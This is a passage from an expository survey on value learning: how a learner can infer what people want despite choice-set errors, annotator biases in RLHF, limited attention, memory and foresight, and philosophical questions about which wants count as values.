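The café walker mistakenly leaves out an option that the learner assumes they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies this kind of error in general. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging and doesn't notice a cheaper pack that contains more. A learner that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

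In their simulations, it often did no harm when the learner assumed the wrong list of options, and the median loss was zero for every type of error they tested. They also proved that the errors cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either list and the learner is as likely to mistake the first list for the second as the second for the first.

The worst losses came when the person had overlooked the best option, and the person's list of options and the learner's guess at that list each contained something the other lacked. In the extreme case, the person's choice is the worst option on the learner's list, so the learner infers the opposite of what the person wants. One simulated person considered only routes that ended at a goal, so they missed a route that avoided lava altogether and took one that crossed some. The learner assumed they had considered the safer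 route and rejected it, so it drew badly wrong conclusions about what they valued.

The shopper's utilities are fixed, and the learner is wrong only about which packs they compared. With choice-set dependence, the utilities themselves change with the options available. Samuelson and Swinkels's diner has noticed everything on the table, but finds refusing less pleasant when a steak is there. Giving the learner the correct list of options would fix its mistake about the shopper but not about the diner. It wouldn't help with the decoy effect either, because the renter has seen the decoy.

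An observer could tell the shopper from the diner by removing an option or pointing it out. The shopper hasn't seen the cheap peanuts, so removing them makes no difference, but pointing them out might change what the shopper buys. Pointing out the steak makes no difference to the diner, who already knows it is there. If the diner was going to refuse the steak, removing it makes the diner better off.

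### People's comparisons and language models

Reward models for language models usually rely on the same assumption of random error. There is growing evidence that the errors of annotators, the people who compare answers to train these models, are not just random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that annotators' inconsistencies in two datasets of human feedback tended to go in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't show which verdict was right, since removing annotators also changes whose opinions count.

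Some annotators may not have a firm preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI-written answers and then explain their choice. On some trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps. One person chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors. The experiment suggests that an annotator's explanation is poor evidence that they had a stable reason for their choice. It doesn't show that 91% of labels are wrong, because real annotation doesn't involve swapped answers.

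Wu also trained reward models on data with a random share of the labels reversed. Reversing 10% of them lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when Wu reversed about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean the model has learned the wrong values. For example, if 80% of people prefer an answer and a random tenth of the labels are reversed, 74% of the labels still favour it.

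Reversing labels did more damage when the comparisons were close, which is probably where people are most easily swayed. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest gaps, 40% of the smaller model's preferences flipped, compared with 23% when Wu reversed those with the largest gaps.

Systematic errors can do much more harm. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) used a collection of about 30,000 multiple-choice questions designed to reveal cognitive biases. They paired the correct answer to each question with a biased one, and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Training a language model on these labels reduced its accuracy on the test questions from 42.4% to 1.8%. When the labels were evenly split, its accuracy after training was 47.9%.

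The trained model was therefore wrong far more often than the annotators it learned from. If three-quarters of the labels favour the biased answer, the Boltzmann rule gives it a reward only about 1.1 higher than the other answer's. But training then pushes the model towards whichever answer scores higher, so the model can end up giving the biased answer nearly every time.

Because the labels were simulated, this experiment shows how a strong bias affects training but not how common such biases are among real annotators. For evidence about people, Horter and colleagues cite *Helpful, harmless, honest?* by D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), on how framing, anchoring and similar effects can shape feedback. They also cite Cheung, Maier and Lieder's *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025) as evidence that models acquire biases during fine-tuning.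 However, a bias in a finished model may have come from the text it was first trained on rather than from annotators. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on comparisons from annotators with and without a particular bias.

Horter and colleagues also lowered β from 1 to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which treats the annotators as less reliable on every comparison. The model still answered fewer than 2% of the questions correctly. We would expect this from Skalse and Abate's theorem, because changing β for every comparison changes how strong a preference seems but not its direction.

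## How can a learner model a person who reasons with limits?

A learner can allow for people's limits by including them in its model of how people choose. It starts with a list of possible people, each with particular wants and particular limits, and calculates how likely each of them would have been to make the choices it observed. It then combines these results with what it believed beforehand, using Bayes' rule:

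P(wants, limits | choices) ∝ P(choices | wants, limits) × P(wants, limits)

The left-hand side is the probability of a particular combination of wants and limits, given the choices. The last term is the probability the learner gave that combination before seeing the choices. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

### Two explanations of the café walker

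Suppose a learner sees the café walker usually stop at the first café. Perhaps the walker compares both cafés, and the first is worth 3 more to them. Or perhaps they prefer the second but are too short-sighted to consider it. With the same numbers as before, the two explanations predict these choices:

| Observation | Prefers the first café | Prefers the second, but is short-sighted |
|---|---|---|
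| Stops at the first café on the way along the road | 95% | 95% |
| Picks the second café when both are close | 5% | 88% |

Suppose the learner starts by giving each explanation a 50% chance. Seeing the person stop at the first café along the road doesn't change these chances, however often it happens, because both explanations predict it equally well. But if the person once picks the second café when both are close, the odds of short-sightedness rise by a factor of about 19, which brings its probability to 95%. If the learner had started by giving short-sightedness only a 10% chance, the same choice would raise it to 67%.

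A learner that assumes everyone compares both cafés gives short-sightedness a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. The list of possible people therefore matters a great deal. Suppose we add someone who plans perfectly but whose tastes depend on where they are standing, so that they prefer the first café from a distance and the second from close by. This person could make exactly the same choices as the short-sighted one, and observing more of those choices would never help the learner tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies when the learner uses Bayes' rule, but the rule makes clear that the normative assumption goes into the list and the starting probabilities.

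### Temptation, false beliefs and unknown biases

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents an early version of this method. It models people who may have false beliefs or discount the future hyperbolically, dividing the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. As with present bias, a person who discounts this way may plan to wait for a larger reward and then change their mind when a smaller one is within reach.

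Some people expect this change of mind and some don't. On Evans and colleagues' map, the shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. A person who doesn't foresee the temptation takes the short route and ends up eating doughnuts, while one who does foresee it takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The detour is good evidence that the person prefers the café, since someone who simply wanted doughnuts would have no reason to take it. But the person might also have taken it because they wrongly believed that a noodle shop along the way was open.

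In one test, the learner observed a person eating doughnuts twice and taking the detour to the café once. It gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, whereas a learner that didn't allow for temptation inferred that they preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues asked 50 people the same question, and 54% said the café. This is weak support for the learner's answer, because the margin of error was 7 percentage points and the result is therefore indistinguishable from an even split. The researchers invented the routes, so there was no real diner whose preferences could confirm either answer.

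This kind of learner can find only the biases that its designers thought of. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the biases from data instead. Their example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. A learner that modelled only impatience might infer that the student enjoyed writing through the night, when the student had underestimated the work.

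Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to plan, producing a policy from a map and a set of rewards. The learner could then search for rewards that made the network reproduce the observed behaviour. Any reward function can explain that behaviour if paired with the right planner, so they needed further assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and either that the learner was given the person's rewards in some of the tasks or that the person was close to optimal. In the second case, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour.

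They tested this on 12 kinds of simulated people, including short-sighted, overconfident and impatient ones, some of whom also made random errors. They measured how much reward the person would get if a perfect planner acted on the inferred rewards.

| Learner's approach | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
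| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from a perfect one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% |

The learner that started from scratch predicted behaviour well, even though the rewards it inferred were almost useless. For people who planned optimally, it predicted 72% of their actions on new maps, compared with 64% for the learner that started from a perfect planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this can happen, so accurate predictions are poor evidence that a learner has correctly inferred what someone wants.

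Shah and colleagues were not very encouraged by the results, because the neural network was an imprecise planner. When the person was optimal, replacing the network with an exact planning calculation raised the score from about 87% to 98.1%. They concluded that the network's imprecision did much more harm than learning the biases did good. That seems too pessimistic in general. Across all 12 kinds of people, the exact calculation averaged only 72%, because it did terribly with some of those who made random errors. An exact planner is better if it closely matches how the person plans, but a learner often won't know whether it does.

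People may also change how they plan over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that several earlier methods, including Evans and colleagues', assume that a person's policy never changes, whereas people often improve with practice.

### Inferring what a driver ignores

More recent methods usually model one limit in detail. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model limited attention. Their driver picks a set of objects to pay attention to at the start of a journey, and then plans as if nothing else were on the road. The probability of picking a set C is proportional to

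exp(V(C) − n(C) + H(C))

where V(C) is the score the driver can expect in the real scene after planning with only those objects in mind, and n(C) is the number of objects, which represents the effort of attending to them. H(C) is the driver's bias. It adds an amount λ for each object of a given type, so a driver with a negative λ for ice tends to overlook it. Someone who learned to drive in southern California might have such a bias.

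In the simplest version, the driver moves across a small grid. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a parked car loses 100, and hitting a traffic cone loses 10. Ice carries no penalty itself, but the car has a 40% chance of slipping sideways on it, possibly into something else. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers, with values of λ for ice, cones and parked cars chosen at random between −50 and 50. The learner was given the scoring system and 125 journeys by each driver, spread over 25 scenes. It then searched for the values of λ that made those journeys most likely.

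The learner estimated the biases about ice and cones well but was much less accurate about parked cars. Banerjee and colleagues explain that a bias is harder to detect when ignoring the object would have serious consequences. Suppose that a driver who overlooks a parked car loses 80 points on average, and that noticing it takes 1 point of effort. For a driver with λ at −50, the balance still favours noticing the car by 80 − 1 − 50 = 29 points, so they practically always notice it. So does a driver with λ at 50, and the learner can't tell them apart. If overlooking a cone loses only 10 points, a driver with λ at −20 will usually ignore it and one with λ at 0 will usually notice it, so their journeys will differ.

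The poor estimate is harmless in those scenes, because the bias never affects what the driver does there. It would matter if the learner used it to predict what the driver would do where parked cars were less dangerous and the bias could affect the driver's actions.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether inverse reinforcement learning could explain a driver's inattention as a preference. They simulated 100 journeys by a driver who tended to ignore ice. They gave the learner the true scoring system and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and a separate bonus for ice between cones, assume random errors, and change the discount rate. The driver had crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the learner's best explanation predicted a driver who mostly avoided one of them, drove more erratically and sometimes never reached the goal.

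So a plausible-looking reward function can't always explain behaviour caused by a limit on reasoning. But the researchers looked for a scene where it would fail, and they allowed only two extra rewards. A learner with more freedom to invent rewards would probably have fitted the journeys better, but also attributed even stranger tastes to the driver.

They then used ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, but the driver was again simulated. Twelve minutes of driving was enough to estimate three biases in which vehicles the driver watched, such as a tendency to focus on those heading in a particular direction. In all of these tests, the learner was given the driver's objective, and Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring objectives and attention together to future work. *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words*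 (2026) also keeps the objective fixed and looks for differences in how individuals decide.

### Forgetting and running out of time

The guest who ate cashews from the bowl but not from the pantry may have forgotten about the pantry. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) shows how a learner could detect such forgetting. The paper's simulated agent sees an object in one room, then has to walk to whichever of two locations contains the same object. At every step, each of its memories of the object is erased with probability θ.

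As in resource rationality, the agent makes the best use of the abilities it has. With perfect memory, it looks once and goes straight to the right location. With θ at 0.4, it looks at the object several times before leaving. This helps because a single memory has only a 22% chance of lasting three steps, but there is a 52% chance that at least one of three memories will last that long. With θ at 0.7, the agent often forgets on the way and goes back to check. With θ at 1, it guesses without looking.

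The learner keeps a set of guesses about θ and, for each one, a set of guesses about what the agent currently remembers. After every step it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted what the agent did. The learner sometimes took a while to distinguish θ = 0.4 from θ = 0.6, because they can lead to similar behaviour. But on average its error fell by 90% within 45 steps and was less than 0.01 after 100 steps.

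Zhu and colleagues used these estimates to train an assistant that could remind the agent of what it had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell it where to go. The assistant learned to give no help to agents with good memories, reminders to moderately forgetful ones, and directions to those who would forget a reminder immediately. It was always given the agent's goal, which was to reach the matching object. But a host who reminded the guest about the pantry would be assuming that the guest wanted more cashews, which the host was still trying to find out.

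People may also stop thinking before they reach the best answer. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) treats the amount of thinking as a hidden quantity that the learner has to infer. In the paper's example, an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes to the blue star when the best route to the orange one becomes harder to work out, even though that route is no longer than before. The Boltzmann rule can't explain this change, because under it, choices depend only on what the options are worth, not on how hard that is to work out.

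With many planning methods, the learner can use a single calculation to work out what the agent would do after different amounts of thinking. These methods improve an answer step by step, so a calculation that runs for 20 steps also produces the answers the agent would have given after 1 step, 2 steps and so on.

Jacob and colleagues tried this on simulated agents that planned between 1 and 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. The learner had to infer both how far ahead each agent planned and what the exits were worth to it. It recovered the planning limits almost perfectly and correctly predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for a learner using the Boltzmann rule. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to mistakes about what the exits were worth. This is discouraging for learning values, because the learner had exactly the right model of how the agents planned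 and still inferred their planning limits more accurately than what they valued.

They also used human data, but in those tests the learner already knew the goal. In a game where one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out of three, modelling how far players reasoned about each other made hardly any difference to accuracy. Accuracy was 84.0% when the researchers grouped players by skill, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann model, and slightly lower than the Boltzmann model's when they grouped games by difficulty. In chess, their method predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for an existing method that also varied between players. Although these gains were small, the estimates of how much players thought were still informative, since they were higher for stronger players and for games with more time per move.

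### Foresight that changes with the situation

People don't always plan equally far ahead. Someone crossing a road may think only about the next second when a car is close. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models this variation using data from 52 people playing a road-crossing game and 47 playing a driving game. The method trains several policies that share one reward function. Each policy adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a rougher estimate for all later rewards. The method then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation.

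| Method | Actions predicted when crossing | Actions predicted when driving |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Foresight varies between rounds of the game | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Foresight varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation without any rewards | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Varying foresight with the situation clearly improved the predictions. Imitation was better still, but it tells us nothing about what the players wanted.

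The new method also found much the same rewards as the standard one. The two sets correlated at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for driving, not far from the roughly 0.80 to 0.88 between separate runs of the same method. The part of the method that adjusts foresight to the situation couldn't have affected the rewards, because Kim and colleagues trained it only after they had fixed the rewards. While learning the rewards, the method gave every length of foresight equal weight. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people plan than about whether a better model of planning changes what we infer they want.

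Kim and colleagues also compared the estimated foresight with questionnaire answers. More impulsive drivers changed their foresight more when another car was near, but this measure varied a lot between training runs. The corresponding result for crossing was not statistically significant.

The methods so far differ in where the behaviour came from and in whether the learner had to work out what the person wanted:

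| Source | Limit | Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | False beliefs, temptation | Invented by the researchers | Inferred |
| Shah and colleagues | Unknown biases | Simulated | Inferred, in one version with help from known rewards |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Attention | Simulated | Given |
| Zhu and colleagues | Memory | Simulated | Given |
| Jacob and colleagues, mazes | Amount of planning | Simulated | Inferred |
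| Jacob and colleagues, colours and chess | Amount of reasoning | Human | Given |
| Kim and colleagues | Foresight | Human | Inferred |

Only Kim and colleagues inferred rewards from the behaviour of real people, in games where the players had a score to aim for.

### Giving less weight to biased comparisons

Developers of language models could use a simpler approach that doesn't require a full model of how annotators think. Horter and colleagues ask a separate language model, the judge, how likely it is that an annotator's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. They then set β separately for each comparison:

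β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(c − D)))

Here D is the judge's estimate of the probability of bias, c is a cut-off, and k sets how sharply β falls as D passes c. The judge assesses both the question and the chosen answer, so a sensible answer to a misleading question keeps most of its weight.

Suppose three annotators choose a biased answer and a fourth chooses the correct one. If β is 1 for everyone, the best-fitting reward is about 1.1 higher for the biased answer. Now let k be 10 and c be 0.5, and suppose the judge's probability of bias is 0.8 for the biased answer and 0.2 for the correct one. Then β is about 0.05 for each of the first three annotators and 0.95 for the fourth. The best-fitting reward is now about 2.6 higher for the correct answer, even though most annotators rejected it.

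Horter and colleagues tested this on the same questions and simulated labels as before. With three biased labels for every unbiased one, training with the standard weighting had cut the language model's accuracy from 42.4% to 1.8%, but training with the judge's weights raised it to 67.6%. With five biased labels for every unbiased one, accuracy with the judge's weights was still 53.5%. The model's score on a separate test of truthfulness barely changed.

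The benefit could be smaller with real annotators, whose biases may be weaker or harder to spot than the simulated ones. The improvement also depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 types of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with standard weighting. Accuracy rose by at most 1 point for the four types where the judge did little better than chance, or worse.

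A judge that consistently confused the biased and correct answers would do harm. In the example with four annotators, swapping its two estimates would make the biased answer's reward about 4.9 higher than the correct answer's, instead of 1.1 higher. To prevent this, Horter and colleagues checked the judge against 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversed its verdicts on the biases where it tended to get them backwards. They could do this because every question had a correct answer.

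Questions about what someone values may not have a right answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer could be paternalistic, but argue that they do so only where psychologists have found that people choose less rationally. In the interview *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), Owain Evans describes someone who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party. A language model acting as judge could classify this as a bias towards immediate pleasure or as a sign that the person values living for the moment. Researchers couldn't check its classification against 20 labelled examples without first deciding how to label them.

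## Which of a person's wants should count as their values?

Anyone who labels the party-goer's choice as a bias or a value needs a reason for the label, and an evolutionary explanation alone does not seem to be enough. If refusing a steak hurts only because our ancestors were bad at judging the risk of famine, perhaps the pain is a mistake that a well-informed person would be better off without. But parents' love for their children also has an evolutionary explanation, and hardly anyone thinks it is a mistake.

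### The pain of refusing a steak

In the steak example, refusing a steak that is present causes the agent pain of 1/4, on a scale where success is worth 1. Someone acting for the agent could treat this pain as a real harm, as a distortion, or as evidence about what is good for the agent.

If the pain really makes the agent worse off, it matters wherever it comes from. Hiding a steak that the agent would have refused anyway makes the agent 1/4 better off. Samuelson and Swinkels compare this to a family outing on which a parent avoids ice-cream parlours. The parent most prefers no ice cream and happy children, then ice cream, and last no ice cream and unhappy children. Even a parent who is certain to refuse ice cream is better off if the children never see the shop. Samuelson and Swinkels say that replacing the children with a primitive part of the parent's own brain gives a decent model of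 choice-set dependence.

If the pain is a distortion, only success matters, and someone acting for the agent should help it overcome the pain. But the agent's feelings improve its decisions as long as its beliefs are poor. In the example, refusing the steak always has a 50% chance of success, but the agent has only a random signal of that chance. The table shows how often the agent succeeds with a steak at hand. The figures follow from the example, though Samuelson and Swinkels don't give them.

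| What the agent knows about refusing | Likes steak and hates refusing it | Cares only about success |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random signal | 56.6% | 54.7% |
| That it succeeds half the time | 56.3% | 58.3% |

The agent does better with the feelings when it has only the signal. Once it knows the truth about refusing, it does better without them, because they make it eat even when eating is the worse choice. The same pain can therefore correct a badly informed person's choices and distort a well-informed person's, although it has the same evolutionary origin in both.

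### Following one's heart

Samuelson and Swinkels favour treating feelings as evidence. In their model, a strong urge to do something means either that it was a very good idea for our ancestors or that our ancestors' information about it was usually unreliable. They say that when an urge conflicts with careful thought, the rational response is to ask how much weight the urge deserves.

Samuelson and Swinkels give pregnancy as an example. Tastes in pregnancy evolved to favour nutrients that the fetus needs, so a craving for pickles and ice cream is some reason to think they are beneficial, even if nobody knows why. The argument is less convincing for ice cream, which our ancestors didn't have. Aversions can be informative too. Scientists discovered only recently that some foods pregnant women come to dislike contain toxins that can cross the placenta. Samuelson and Swinkels also suggest that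 discomfort about a business deal is probably relevant information, because knowing whom to trust has always been important.

Other urges deserve less weight. An urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter made sense when food might run out, but most readers are much less likely to starve than their ancestors were. Evolution made sex enjoyable because it led to children, but someone may not want children. An urge is useful evidence only if the conditions it evolved for still hold and the person wants what it used to achieve.

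Allowing for a feeling also risks counting it twice, because the feeling already affects the choice. Suppose the agent with the steak raised its estimate of the benefit of eating by 3/8 to allow for its feelings, but still had them. It would then refuse only if its signal for refusing was more than 3/4 above its chance of success from eating. This never happens in the example, so the agent would always eat. Samuelson and Swinkels avoid this problem by assuming that our ancestors did not systematically draw conclusions from their own emotions.

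### Can a learner start from evolution?

A learner might use evolution to predict which biases people have. Armstrong and Mindermann object that human goals are not evolution's goals, which rules out treating reproduction as what people really want. They add that the approach would be extremely difficult in practice.

However, a learner could use evolution to predict people's wants without assuming that they want to reproduce. The simulated bird, for example, ate far more worms when its designers rewarded it for novelty. Someone who knew that the designers wanted it to eat worms, and that it ignored where it had already looked, might have guessed that it would be rewarded for novelty. They wouldn't have to conclude that the bird cared only about worms.

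This is probably the strongest case for starting from evolution, but it leaves a lot undecided. If a liking for steak and too much optimism about eating it lead to the same behaviour, selection can favour one over the other only if that one was easier to produce. A liking was probably easier to produce than knowledge of nutrition, as Samuelson and Swinkels argue, but general optimism about food might have been just as easy. The learner would also need to know how good our ancestors' information was.

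*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests using resource rationality as the normative assumption and giving more weight to decisions people made after longer thought. This would exclude the person who wants to be ill and fails every time. The learner still could not tell whether the steak eater has a liking or a false belief, because a person with either could make equally good use of limited thought.

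### Does an evolutionary origin undermine a want?

Philosophers have also used evolution to cast doubt on people's values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain the reasoning with an example. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Proponents of evolutionary debunking arguments claim that natural selection likewise shaped our values without regard to what is good or right, so we have no justification for them. Some apply the argument to particular values, such as egoism or favouring our own species, and others to all moral values.

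The debunking argument is much less convincing for likings than for beliefs. If a pill made you enjoy olives, finding out about it wouldn't make them taste worse, and a host who wanted to please you should still serve them. Similarly, learning why it hurts to refuse a steak doesn't make it hurt any less. Debunking matters only if someone treats the pain as evidence, and then its force depends on what the pain is supposed to show. Selection favoured what helped our ancestors survive, so an aversion to a food can be good evidence that the food is poisonous. But a feeling that strangers matter less than relatives is poor evidence that they do, unless moral facts depend on our attitudes, as the facts of etiquette do. Dale and Saad doubt that even this view of morality escapes debunking completely.

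Dale and Saad are mainly concerned with how an AI system would respond to debunking arguments. Inverse reinforcement learning might give it the right values, but it could still abandon them after encountering such an argument. Training it on examples of good responses would be hard because experts disagree about which responses are good. A system that learned to reject favouritism towards our own species might go on to reject people's special concern for their friends and family.

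They recommend that AI systems err on the side of changing their values too little, because a wrong response to a debunking argument could make a safe system dangerous, while a correct one would not make a dangerous system safe. They also suggest giving power to a group of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when enough of them agreed. This caution is sensible for a powerful system, though it means keeping any values that the arguments rightly undermine.

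### Is there a true preference underneath?

Economists who judge policies by people's choices have to decide what to do when the choices conflict. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed discarding a choice when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options. For example, if an American tourist in London looks the wrong way and steps in front of a bus, that doesn't show that the tourist wanted to be hit. Among the choices that remain, A counts as better than B only if the person never chooses B when A is available.

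This can leave some options unranked. The apartment hunter chose B over A at first, but A over B once the decoy C was on the list, so neither counts as better than the other. A still counts as better than C. If a test showed that the apartment hunter had misread the scores when C was on the list, an economist could discard that choice, and B would count as better than A. But an economist can't tell from the choices alone which one was the mistake.

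In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that many economists who try to correct people's choices picture a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychology that makes mistakes. The three see no good reason to believe this inner agent exists. The apartment example makes their doubt plausible. A renter who adds up the scores perfectly gets 13 for both A and B, and still has to decide how much size matters compared with location. If the decoy changes how much the renter cares about size, there may be no reasoning error to correct and no hidden preference to find.

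Others rely on informed deliberation. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, assume that we learn more about what matters to a person from choices closer to those they would make after full deliberation and without errors. They cite the philosopher Daniel Hausman's view that attributing a consistent preference to someone, even if it doesn't really exist, can be useful as an account of what matters to that person, which the person can accept or dispute.

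Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that getting closer to ideal conditions might not always help. In the steak eater model, for example, learning the truth about refusing lowers the agent's success from 56.6% to 56.3% if its feelings stay the same. It also doesn't remove the pain of refusing, which is the same whatever the agent believes. An observer who relied on informed choices would therefore have to count avoiding the pain among the person's values, unless the person would rather be rid of the pain.

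### The reasons behind a preference

A ranking of someone's options doesn't include the reasons behind it. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, gives an example from American law, which traditionally gave landowners unlimited ownership of the air above their land. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Knowing why landowners wanted control over their land helps us work out whether they should mind the change, but a list of their earlier preferences would not tell us why.

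Sotala proposes that values are concepts that people associate with good or bad feelings because of past rewards. These feelings depend on context. For example, rats usually dislike an intensely salty taste, but they want and like it when they are short of salt. On this account, a want that changes with the situation need not be a mistake, so the pain of refusing can't be dismissed just because it depends on which options are available.

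Sotala also distinguishes wanting from liking, which involve different processes in the brain, and tentatively gives priority to liking. On this view, someone who craves cashews but doesn't enjoy them has little reason to value eating them. Sotala admits that the account doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher aims, and that it is not yet specific enough to make new predictions.

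Reasons can also help a learner predict wants it has never observed. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) describes Miriam, who wants a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid flu. If having flu is worth −100 to her, and she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 10% to 4%, then being vaccinated is worth 6 to her. If she learned that the vaccine didn't work, being vaccinated would be worth nothing to her. The paper leaves open what an AI system should do for someone who smokes only because they wrongly believe it is harmless.

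The smoker's want is easier to call a mistake than the steak eater's, because it depends on a belief we can check. People like steak for its own sake, so correcting a belief about nutrition would not stop them liking it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences should not be the target at all. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and sometimes cannot rank two options. Someone choosing between a democracy where they would probably be poor and a secure life without political freedom might neither prefer one nor think them equally good. A utility function cannot represent this, because it gives every option a number.

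They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should help agree on these standards. A good host, for example, might ask before refilling the bowl of cashews, without trying to work out what the guest truly values. This would often be enough, but a good assistant still needs some view of what a person wants when their requests conflict, and people may disagree about what it should do then.

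### Statements, regret and avoidance

Asking people about their goals may not reveal which wants they endorse, because people can be wrong about their own reasons. Wu's participants, for example, defended answers they had rejected. Sotala describes research by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in which people condemned a brother and sister in a story for having sex. They mentioned the risk of birth defects, although the story said that the couple had used two forms of contraception. Haidt concludes that people usually reach a moral judgement first and look for reasons afterwards. What people say also depends on who is asking, so a dieter might give a doctor and a friend different answers.

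Regret can show that a choice went against what someone wanted. In one task, children get the treats on whichever tray they do *not* point at. Three-year-olds understand the rule but often point at the tray with five treats anyway, so they get the two on the other tray. Sotala suggests that they were probably unhappy, although the researchers didn't report how they reacted. It would be wrong to conclude from their choice that they preferred two treats.

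But regret can mislead too. The steak refuser feels bad after refusing even when refusing was the right choice. And if Robson and Samuelson are right that people's standards shift once they know how a choice turned out, their disappointment does not show that they chose badly.

People's choices about which options to face also give some evidence about their values. The temptation experiments suggest that some people will pay to avoid an option they would refuse, which supports treating the pain as a real harm. However, these choices also depend on context. Someone choosing a restaurant while smelling steak on the grill is already facing temptation, and someone who has just eaten a large meal may underestimate how tempted they will be later.

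### What happens when people can revise their choices?

In several experiments, researchers have shown people their own inconsistent choices and let them decide what to change. For *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied 110 people, mostly Ohio State University students. Participants first decided whether to let each of six rules of consistent choice, including the independence of irrelevant alternatives, determine their choices between gambles. To check that people weren't just agreeing with everything, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule. People accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time.

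They then chose between gambles themselves. In one example, a person picked a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 when a decoy, a 20% chance of $7, was also available, but picked the 40% chance of $6 without the decoy. Accepting a rule didn't make people more likely to follow it. They broke rules 30% of the time when they had accepted them and 24% of the time when they had declined them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

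Whenever someone's choices broke a rule they had accepted, the researchers showed them the rule and the choices together. The person could then change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

| Response | All six rules (468 violations) | Irrelevant alternatives (63) | Opposite rules (124) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed choices to fit the rule | 47% | 78% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 2% | 35% |
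| Left the conflict | 37% | 19% | 33% |

The 78% suggests that most people who had accepted this rule saw violations of it as mistakes. It doesn't show which gamble they really preferred, because they could become consistent by changing their choice either with the decoy or without it. The 20% in the last column suggests that some people will change their choices to fit almost any rule they have accepted.

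This problem was worse in an online follow-up with 500 people, which tested a more complicated rule about mixing gambles. Far more people accepted the rule than its opposite (75% against 25%). But when people's choices broke a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit it in 31% of cases, whether it was the standard rule or its opposite.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and repeated the test for irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. They found good evidence that people regard violations of that rule and of transitivity as mistakes, but no good evidence for the other four rules. They suggest that people may not recognise violations of more complicated rules even when someone points them out.

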